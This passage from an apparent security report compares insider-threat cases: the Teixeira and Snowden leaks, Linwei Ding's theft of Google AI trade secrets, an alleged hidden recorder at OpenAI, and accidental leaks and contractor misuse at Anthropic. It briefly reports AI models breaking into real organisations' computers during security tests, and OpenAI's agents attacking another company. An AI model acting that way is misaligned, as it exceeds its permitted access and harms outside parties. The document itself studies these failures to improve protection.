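The published findings do not show which of these the wing adopted. The printing controls look the most useful, because they would have made it harder for Teixeira to take whole documents home. They would not have prevented his earlier method, which was to read reports on screen and reproduce them from memory or handwritten notes. To stop that, the Air Force would have had to block maintenance accounts from opening intelligence reports.

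### Edward Snowden and the NSA's two-person rule

American intelligence agencies had faced a similar problem in 2013, when Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of classified files he had copied from the National Security Agency (NSA). Snowden was a contractor who had worked as a systems administrator for the agency in Hawaii. Administrators keep an organisation's computers running, so they often have permission to open files across the whole system, including ones they have no professional reason to read.

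Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, told Congress in June 2013 that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its system administrators. In August he said it also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent, mostly by automating their work. Automation goes further than a two-person rule because it reduces the number of people who have access.

The Inspector General's summary does not discuss Snowden, so any explanation of why neither idea protected the network at Otis is an inference. The simplest is that Alexander was describing rules for the NSA's own administrators, which did not bind a Guard unit on Cape Cod. The unit also may not have thought of Teixeira as the same kind of risk. He was a junior airman who repaired workstations, and he did not need an administrator's privileges to read JWICS. A rule that requires two people to approve a change to a server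 does not stop one person from reading a web page and printing it.

Staffing would have been another obstacle, because if two members of a three-person crew stay together, the third is alone. The wing would have needed at least a fourth person each night, or all three would have had to move around the building together, leaving the phones unanswered. Either would have been hard to justify for a shift whose main job was to look after the air conditioning, unless someone recognised that the crew was also alone with Top Secret papers and a printer.

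Even a two-person rule might not have been enough at Otis. Somebody noticed Teixeira on all four recorded occasions, and most of these witnesses told a supervisor, but their reports did not reach anyone willing and able to cut off his access.

### Engineers who keep AI clusters running

AI companies also depend on support staff at odd hours. A cluster is a large group of linked computers that trains or runs a model, and its machines can fail at any time of day. The engineer who answers an alarm at three in the morning may need broad permissions to find the fault, and like Teixeira may have no professional reason to read most of what those permissions open. (Some AI systems also run overnight with no human on duty, which is a different problem.)

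The comparison is closest for algorithmic insights, because an engineer can read a research memo on a company's internal network as easily as Teixeira read a report on JWICS. Model weights are too large to print or copy out by hand.

A company can try to separate repair work from access to files more strictly than the Air Force did. Its technicians can replace a broken machine without permission to open the files on it. The separation is harder to maintain for an engineer who has to work out why a training run keeps crashing, because the cause may be in the code, the data or the model itself. Managers then have to decide how much that engineer may see, and whether the extra access ends when the problem is fixed.

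Some of the differences make the AI company's position worse. Teixeira had to be inside a guarded building to use JWICS, where a colleague could see his screen. An engineer on call may be working from home, so the company has only its computer records, which help only if somebody reviews them. The company also can't threaten most of its staff with 15 years in prison for mishandling military secrets, although it can usually withdraw an employee's access within minutes, without consulting another organization.

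A government facility that runs AI models on a classified network would resemble Otis more closely, with cleared technicians, a locked building and probably a thinly staffed night shift.

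## The theft of AI secrets from Google by an engineer, 2022 to 2026

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google found out only at the end of December 2023, after someone outside the company reported that Ding had been pitching his own start-up to investors in Beijing. Unlike Teixeira, who had no professional reason to read the intelligence he leaked, Ding had legitimate access through his job to confidential material about Google's AI data centres. Google had cameras at its doors, logs of employees' uploads and an alert for almost exactly the trick that Ding used to hide a trip to China.

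In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which means stealing them while intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison.

### Nineteen months from first upload to discovery

Ding joined Google in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to The Wire China's detailed account of the trial, he first had contact with a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter introduced him to six companies with little success before one introduction led to a job offer from Rongshu, a start-up in Beijing. The main dates up to the FBI's search come from that account and the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

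| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads his first 129 files, in the same month as a video call with Rongshu's chairman |
| 13 June 2022 | Emails begin to arrive from Rongshu about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Ding stays in China and meets investors on Rongshu's behalf |
| 2 May 2023 | He makes the last of the first series of uploads |
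| 30 May 2023 | He applies to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, on behalf of his own company, Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files from China, to a second personal account, and Google notices |
| 8 December 2023 | He tells a Google investigator that he isn't leaving, and signs a statement that he has deleted everything |
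| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the Beijing presentation and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |
| March 2024 | Arrest in Newark, California |
| 29 January 2026 | The jury finds him guilty on all 14 counts |

Prosecutors argued that Ding's uploads followed the needs of his business, and that he copied more documents when investors wanted more technical detail. The judge agreed about the motive, writing that there was "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

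### What the files described

The files described the machines on which Google trains and runs its models, but did not contain model weights. The seven categories of trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and the systems it builds from GPUs, the AI chips it buys from another company. They also covered a custom network card and the software that lets thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. These secrets are closest to algorithmic insights, although they concern the hardware and its software more than the models.

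The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. The Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) listed more than 500 files. *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reported that the four counts at the engineer's arrest all concerned chips and data-centre software. The second indictment raised the total to more than 1,000 files. By the trial, the government counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets. The FBI had searched the engineer's accounts in January 2024, so the later increases may reflect slow sorting more than new discoveries.

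A cap on outgoing traffic would hardly have delayed Ding, because 14,000 pages take up very little space compared with model weights.

### Permission to read

The indictment describes access to all seven categories as restricted to employees whose duties related to the subject. But Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Both descriptions can't be true of the same document. Google did have some working restrictions, since its system refused Ding permission to open certain documents when he looked through the company's intranet two days after resigning.

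A stricter need-to-know rule might have reduced what he could take, but probably not by much. He worked on TPUs, GPUs and linking chips together, so even a careful manager would have given him access to many of the files he later stole.

### Why the monitoring missed the uploads

Google had software to catch employees who sent confidential files out of its network. Ding copied the material in a way that removed the identifying details on which the software relied. A member of Google's security team explained this at the trial, where witnesses also described how much data the company collects. One system records about three trillion data points a day on employees' activity, and another records six million uploads and downloads. (With so many events, even an accurate alarm can produce a large number of false ones.)

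Google had recorded Ding's uploads since May 2022, and investigators found a year of them when they finally searched his network history. Until then, nobody had a reason to look him up, and the automated tools had not flagged him. The government's records of what Teixeira opened had the same weakness.

The software did catch Ding's later uploads, in December 2023. He had sent 66 files to a personal account, some of which contained information about Google employees, so the security team worried that he might be leaving and planning to recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, interviewed him by video on 8 December. Ding said he wanted the files as evidence of his work and denied having another job. Fuller had him sign a "self-deletion affidavit", a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and destroyed any Google material, and then closed the case.

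That decision is harder to excuse than missing the uploads in 2022, because Google now had a suspect. A search of his upload history would have found the rest of his uploads three weeks earlier, but Google relied on his word instead. The affidavit had its own abbreviation, which suggests that it was a standard form and that Google saw employees saving work files as a common and mostly innocent problem.

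The delay gave Ding time to download the stolen trade secrets to his own computer. He did this less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, so he must have done it after he signed the affidavit. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific" in an interview with The Wire China.

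### A badge in California and a laptop in China

Before one trip to China, Ding gave his employee badge to his intern and asked her to scan it at the office from time to time. She did so on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023. Fuller interviewed Ding on the last of those days. Google's door records placed Ding in his California office, but he was in China, answering questions at one in the morning. Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office.

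Google compared badge scans with the internet addresses from which employees logged in, and a mismatch was supposed to generate an "Impossible Location Signal" and notify the security team. According to The Wire China, which gave no reason, the company failed to flag the difference between the locations of Ding's badge and his laptop.

The intern's testimony offers a possible explanation. She said that after Google began requiring people to return to the office in 2023, it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another. If she is right, the requirement gave employees a reason to falsify records that Google's security team depended on. Mismatches between badge and laptop records may then have become too common to attract attention, although a login from China should still have stood out.

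The intern said Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and she may have thought she was helping him avoid an attendance rule. Her carelessness made things easier for a malicious insider. An intern must also find it awkward to refuse a favour to the engineer she works for. Some secure buildings have entry vestibules that prevent badge sharing, but Google's front entrance evidently accepted the badge no matter who held it.

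The scans did more harm than a gap in the record would have. If Ding's badge had gone unused for two weeks, a manager might have asked where he was. The false record made that question seem unnecessary, much as the falsified inventory sheet at Los Alamos did in 2004. A camera at the entrance had filmed the intern, but investigators did not look at the footage until 29 December, when they already suspected Ding.

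### Two jobs that Google did not know about

Google's employment agreement prohibited outside work that competed with the company or conflicted with its interests. The rule depended largely on employees declaring such work, and Ding never mentioned Rongshu or Zhisuan.

Ding's absences might have exposed him. Google told employees to report remote work from abroad, and it automatically limited network access for people travelling to certain countries, including China. He spent almost five months there from October 2022, and the indictment doesn't explain what Google thought he was doing. In December 2023 he still uploaded files from Google's network while in China, so either the limits did not cover uploads or Google's systems did not detect his location.

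A background check when Google hired Ding would not have helped, because he first talked to the recruiter more than a year after he joined. He was also prepared to deceive people both inside and outside Google. His application to MiraclePlus named a Google vice president as a reference, and prosecutors said Ding had set up the email account used to reply in the vice president's name.

### The tip from outside

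Ding's pitch to investors depended on his connection with Google. At the Beijing event, he showed a slide that described him as one of fewer than ten people who had built, or could build, a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. The next day, MiraclePlus published a summary that described his work at Google. Google heard about the presentation about five weeks later, and it is not publicly known who told the company.

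Google suspended Ding's access to the intranet within an hour of hearing about the presentation, but didn't lock his work laptop until the next morning. At 7:30 that morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. Half an hour later he began to delete thousands of copied files from the laptop, and Google locked it half an hour after that. The deletions did little to hide the copying, because Google had its logs and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of the files in his personal account.

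Google collected the laptop on 4 January and referred the case to the FBI the next day. The tip had come less than ten days before Ding was due to leave for Beijing.

### Whether the documents were secret

Information is a trade secret under American law only if it is not publicly known, its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it, and its secrecy gives it economic value. The defence disputed that Google's information met any of these conditions. Some of the technology already appeared in Google's patents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that some documents had no confidentiality notice, while others had one they didn't need, including an image of a cartoon. Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said of the labelling that "no one seemed to know what the system was."

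The defence compared each document to one piece of a complex puzzle. Its expert witness, Steve Novak, testified that nobody could replicate Google's system from the 105 documents. He accepted that some of the information would be valuable to competitors (Miller, 2026, *Google supercomputing tech couldn't be copied using stolen docs, US jury hears*). Prosecutors replied that the documents would have let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both positions can be true, because documents can save a competitor years of work without being enough to build the whole system.

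His lawyers also said the files were personal notes he had kept to remember his work. They said he had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the alleged secrets to anyone.

The jury took about three hours to convict him on all seven counts of trade secret theft and all seven of espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). It evidently thought Google's precautions were reasonable, which is a much lower standard than effective. The defence's argument should still worry AI companies, because opening a folder to the whole company makes theft easier and also lets the thief's lawyers argue that the contents were never secret.

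### A shorter sentence than prosecutors wanted

On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld Ding's trade secret convictions but acquitted him of espionage. He reasoned that Ding had finished the thefts in the spring of 2023, while the evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. Prosecutors pointed to the download in December 2023, but at a hearing in May the judge had doubted that moving files Ding "already stole" counted as a new theft, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. He concluded that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

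Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but Chhabria thought this too low for the offence. In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's business network while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, puts the number of sanctioned entities at five.

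At sentencing the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Less than two weeks earlier, in the acquittal order, he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The second description is more worrying for Google, because Ding went undetected for 19 months even though he publicised his Google experience on stage and relied on a borrowed badge and a false statement to hide what he was doing. A careful thief who stayed away from conferences might have lasted much longer.

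### What a closed network would have changed

The Ding case is closer to what a modern AI developer faces than the Los Alamos and Otis cases are, because Ding worked for a company that builds leading AI models and took technology used to train them. One difference is that a smaller developer, with a few thousand employees, has fewer uploads to examine than Google does, and colleagues there might notice sooner that somebody has been away for weeks.

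In a classified AI programme, an air gap would have stopped Ding from uploading anything to a personal cloud account, so he would have had to carry the documents out, as Teixeira did. The air gap would not have stopped him from lending his badge or taking a second job, and a security clearance would have helped only if officials kept checking on him after granting it.

An air gap and better monitoring of uploads would not have stopped Ding from sharing what he remembered. In August 2022 Rongshu's chairman asked him to tell the company's software team about Google's internal library. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When the chairman asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that it applied to the documents but not to a person's knowledge after leaving the job. He was still working for Google, and a talk to that team would have left no trace in Google's upload logs.

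## A hidden recorder in an OpenAI conference room, 2026

Prosecutors in San Francisco accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, of collecting the company's secrets by hiding a recorder where executives held meetings. Upload logs would not reveal such a device either. OpenAI's security staff found it on 30 September 2026, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is presumed innocent. Nearly everything known about his conduct comes from prosecutors and OpenAI, and no jury has heard the evidence. If the allegations are true, he was a malicious insider who exploited an unmonitored meeting room and calendars that an engineer could search.

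### What prosecutors allege

Alfozan, 35, is a Saudi national and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI in July 2025. The criminal complaint, summarised in the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), describes a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. The television was in an executive conference room where staff often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI determined that someone installed the device on about 28 September.

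Alfozan was not authorized to use the room or join its meetings, but cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near it on several earlier dates. The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports nearly a dozen in September, while Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports eight.

According to the complaint, he had already been asking an internal AI tool about OpenAI's meeting rooms and their calendars from 17 August to 16 September. From 24 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a recorder. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) lists some of the prompts, which covered recording only when people speak, adding Wi-Fi and encrypting the memory card. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* cites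 prosecutors as saying he also altered the device so no data could pass between it and the television. The television presumably supplied only power.

OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) identifies it as a Seeed Xiao ESP32-S3, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists. The two descriptions are compatible, since the encryption kept OpenAI from reading the card. But if an engineer can build such a device from hobby parts with a chatbot's help, a company can't assume that only spy agencies will plant one.

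### Two days or three weeks of recording

Later court filings make it doubtful that OpenAI caught the recorder within two days, although the installation date suggests it did. On 23 November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

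Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which relays a Financial Times report, attributes more than 160 hours of recordings to the conference-room device and says at least one recording was of a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. But a recorder in place from 28 to 30 September could have captured at most 72 hours, so much of the material must have come from an earlier placement or another device. Prosecutors say Alfozan's phone held photographs of at least one other concealed recorder and of electronic equipment in other OpenAI meeting rooms. If they are right, he had been recording his colleagues for about three weeks before anyone noticed.

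According to the November filing, Alfozan sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He also appears to have uploaded at least some of the recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a document marked confidential that seemed to set out the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

OpenAI had said on 13 October that it had no indication of Alfozan improperly accessing or taking model weights, source code or customer data. The recorded conversations and photographed contract found later fall outside those three categories, so they don't contradict the statement, but they show how little it covered. Nobody has publicly shown that the recordings reached another person, although the Dropbox uploads make that harder to rule out.

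### How OpenAI found the device and a suspect

A team that searches OpenAI's offices for hidden surveillance equipment found the recorder during a sweep of the room, the company told Forlini (2026) for *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. OpenAI therefore did better than Google, which needed an outside tip to discover what Ding had done. The sweeps were evidently too infrequent or too narrow to catch the recordings from earlier in September.

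The conference room had no security camera when someone planted the device. This was defensible because a camera in an executive meeting room also films whiteboards and laptop screens, and someone then has to protect the footage. A camera in the corridor, facing the door, would have avoided most of this problem.

OpenAI says it used its own AI models to understand the recorder, work out where it had come from and identify the employee who had planted it. The models' contribution is hard to judge because OpenAI has given little detail and did not respond when the Los Angeles Times asked for more. Investigators also had corridor footage and a month of questions to an internal tool, which might have led a person to the same employee.

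After the discovery, OpenAI put a camera in the room. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television, where the recorder had been. That day he also left a bag unattended in another room, and security staff opened it, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*. They found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder similar to the first. The bag gave investigators some of their best evidence.

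Forlini calls Alfozan's return to the room a continued breakdown in security. OpenAI told her that before dismissing him, it suspended his network access, restricted his movement in the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. It gave no dates for these steps, so he may have returned before they took effect. Investigators may also have left the room open to see who came back, since OpenAI was coordinating the timing of the dismissal with the FBI. Waiting can produce evidence, but it gives a suspect time to destroy files or leave the country. Prosecutors say Alfozan had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, three days after his arrest.

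### An eavesdropping charge and no espionage charge

The indictment of 27 October accuses Alfozan of intercepting oral communications. It does not mention theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, the two charges a jury considered in Ding's case. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. Eavesdropping should be easier to prove than either of those charges, because prosecutors do not have to show that anything he recorded was a trade secret or that he meant to help a foreign government.

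Prosecutors have told the court that Alfozan exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026 with a member of the Saudi royal family, who urged him to join a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They say he agreed but wanted to wait until he had earned his OpenAI shares. They also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, including its minister, in August and September. Some of these contacts were not secret, since the minister attended a round table that Alfozan hosted. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no special or covert ties to the Saudi government, and say he gave investigators access to his phone.

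Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused to release the engineer on 19 October because he might flee. Prosecutors said in November that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At a hearing on 24 November, one of them said his computer contained trade-secret material. The two statements are compatible because having a recording of a secret does not by itself prove theft. Tse remarked that day that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

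Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send him back to jail, and a hearing on their request was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Prosecutors say they are still investigating, so they could add charges.

### Why talk and screens are harder to guard than weights

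A company can confine its model weights to a few secured servers, but not its algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain these insights, and single out conversations and visible screens as channels that need hardly any bandwidth.

The amount of data involved is tiny. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, 160 hours of uninterrupted talk is about 1.4 million words. The capped connection that would take 44 hours to transfer two terabytes of weights could transfer those words as plain text in about a second. A recorder that someone collects by hand, or that sends its files over its own Wi-Fi link, may never use the company's network.

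To help developers decide how much protection to buy, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, which match the five attacker classes that RAND uses for weights. A developer first has to protect the underlying model to a suitable standard, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. It may then choose a lower level for insights than for weights, so a company that thought thieves mainly wanted its weights might aim for the fourth level for weights and the second for insights. That can be a sensible use of money, but it leaves meeting rooms poorly protected.

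The third level for insights adds formal labels for sensitive information, networks divided into sections, and a programme to detect insider threats. The fourth and fifth can involve closed rooms shielded against stray electronic signals, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on researchers' travel and communications. Shielding would have stopped a hidden recorder from transmitting to somebody outside the room, but not from saving speech on a memory card for its owner to collect later. To prevent that, a company needs to ban electronics from the room and have someone enforce the ban, because a thumb-sized device fits easily in a pocket.

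A SCIF has such a rule, so the case applies only partly to a classified programme. An employee who hid a recorder there would have to get it past the entrance and back out. But government secrets can also be at risk outside government buildings. Prosecutors say OpenAI executives met government officials in the same conference room in the days around the installation. Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone discussed classified matters there, but the officials' privacy depended on how well a private company monitored its meeting rooms.

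### How much an engineer could look up

Several former OpenAI employees were not surprised by news of the recorder, according to a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express published in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that staff had been warning managers and the board about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came to think management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. The table lists three of their concerns.

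| | What people familiar with OpenAI described | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Most of it sat in one shared repository, so anyone with access could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work | Much of the most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls; the shared one does not contain all the code, critical details of the models, or the weights |
| Research notes | The company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, a messaging service | It has restricted access to sensitive work |
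| Internal tools | Nobody regularly reviewed the security of tools such as the sandboxes where researchers stress-test models, and staff changed these tools without always checking for new weaknesses | It now reviews its internal tools regularly |

The two sides hardly disagree about research notes and tools, because the sources mostly describe the past and OpenAI describes the present. They mainly disagree about the code. OpenAI concedes in its reply that the shared repository held a good part of the company's code, but an outsider can't determine how much a reader could learn from it. The repository was so large, dense and complicated that its size may have deterred some attackers. AI agents can now search that much material, so size no longer offers much protection.

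People outside the company could also get into the shared repository. In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a model made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Wide permissions made each account a valuable target, and the researchers used them to reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

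### The 2023 break-in and Aschenbrenner's memo

OpenAI had an earlier warning in 2023, when an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4, then its leading model. To show that the damage was limited, OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If its account is right, employees had been discussing details of the model where every colleague could read them, and the hacker did not have to get past any internal barrier to find them.

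Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the break-in. Neither the break-in nor the Alfozan case proves him right about China, but his broader worry, that an intruder would find a lot to read once inside, fits what the hacker reportedly took.

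Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's chief information security officer in October 2024. In August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive in charge of product development, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one person familiar with the matter. This came after the Hacktron break-in and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, but before anyone found the recorder. On the day it fired Alfozan, OpenAI also said it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

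After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced in a blog post that it was planning its "next internal security sprint". A sprint can fix known weaknesses but is less suited to controlling permissions, which tend to spread again as people change teams and start new projects. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that the leading companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and doubts that they will accept the delay that tighter security brings.

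### Quick answers from an internal AI tool

Alfozan allegedly did much of his preparation by putting questions to a tool that Antena 3 identifies as Codex, an OpenAI product. According to Kikar HaShabbat, he asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room would host that day. Antena 3 says he repeatedly asked Codex about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Ministry officials visited OpenAI's offices on 9 September. He asked about the visit and later requested internal background on the meeting, such as Slack messages. He also looked for the OpenAI officials most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers.

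Without such a tool, an employee would have had to know which calendar to open and which of many Slack channels to search, then piece the results together. An AI tool with access to those systems can do this from one plainly worded question. Companies usually let these tools search whatever the person asking is allowed to open, so the tool need not break any access rule. Each item it finds may also be harmless on its own. A room's calendar is open so that people can book the room, and a message about visitors helps the reception desk prepare badges. But together, such items can reveal who will be in which room, when, and what they are likely to discuss. Baker and Hamilton had warned of the same effect with the documents on the Los Alamos drives.

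The news reports give Alfozan's questions but not the answers he received, so it is unclear how much the tool mattered to the alleged plan. He could also have learned a lot by looking into the room through a window, if it had one. Either way, the sensible remedy is to tighten the underlying permissions, because an AI tool will search whatever they allow. A calendar, for example, can show most employees that a room is busy without showing them who is meeting there.

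The logs at Otis and Google recorded which files an employee had opened or copied, but written questions to these tools can also show investigators what the employee was trying to find out. Nothing public suggests that Alfozan's questions raised an alarm during the month he asked them. An automatic alarm would have had trouble identifying them as suspicious anyway, because he was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and had personally hosted the minister, so he had innocent reasons to ask about a Saudi visit.

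A government agency that connects an AI model to a classified network will face the same problem. Teixeira had to browse JWICS to find intelligence reports. A technician with his permissions and a good search tool could get a summary of everything the network held on a subject within seconds, unless the agency had first limited what a maintenance account could read.

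## Configuration mistakes and contractor access at Anthropic, 2026

Ding stole trade secrets deliberately, and prosecutors say Alfozan was a spy, but in 2026 Anthropic had several security failures in which no employee appears to have meant harm. In March the company accidentally published internal documents and the source code of one of its products. In April outsiders reached a restricted model through a contractor's access. Between January and July, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests, because the test machines had an internet connection that nobody at the company knew about. Anthropic published much of the detail itself, so the number of incidents listed here does not show that it is more careless than its competitors.

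### Website files that were public by default

Anthropic stored the pages, images and documents for its website in an outside supplier's content management system. Uploaded files were public unless staff changed a setting to make them private, and anyone could query the system for its contents without logging in. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that close to 3,000 unpublished files were exposed this way.

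Most of the files were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet made public. In the draft, Anthropic warned of unprecedented cybersecurity risks and set out a cautious release plan, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*. Other files described a private retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic said the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data, but the draft announcement could still have alerted potential thieves to a model worth stealing.

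Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the material. Fortune told Anthropic on 26 March, and the company closed public access that day. It is unclear how long the files had been open because, as iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened* points out, Anthropic did not publish the specifics. AI Productivity's *How Anthropic's CMS Misconfiguration Leaked the Claude "Mythos" Model* says the draft was readable from 13 March, but that date is unconfirmed. Some of the unused images came from older blog posts and may have been open for much longer.

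Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said its AI tools had played no part. Anyone who uploaded a private file could have noticed the setting, as could whoever set up the system, but that person was better placed to act. A single decision to make files private by default would have replaced thousands of small decisions by uploaders.

### A debugging file in a software update

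The second accident came within days and involved Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, which developers download from a public registry called npm. *Inside Claude Code*, a newsletter article, dates the faulty release to 30 March. The release contained an internal debugging file that let outsiders recover about 500,000 lines of source code. Chaofan Shou found the file and announced it on X. Anthropic withdrew the release promptly, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies of the code.

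Accounts differ on how the file exposed the code. *Inside Claude Code* describes it as a key for unscrambling the published program. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), it pointed to an archive of the full code on Anthropic's cloud storage. If Axios is right, Anthropic made a second error by leaving the archive open to outsiders who knew where it was.

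The release exposed the product's "harness", the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it does, but did not contain model weights. The harness is a source of algorithmic insights, and Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that competitors could use it to improve their own products.

Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". Paz thought somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. The company denied this, but the denial is not very reassuring because it implies that staff followed the safeguards and the file got through anyway. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025, so Anthropic already knew this could happen. In its statement, the company promised new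 measures but did not describe them.

### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and limited access to about 40 companies, which were to use its hacking ability to find and fix flaws in their own software. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one of them worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and that the group used that person's credentials.

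They had credentials but still needed to find the model, so they guessed its online location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices. Other hackers had learned of those practices by breaking into Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models. The contractor's access therefore seems to have been broader than the work required, and the restricted model's location was predictable.

The group used the model regularly for about two weeks, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's environment or affected its own systems.

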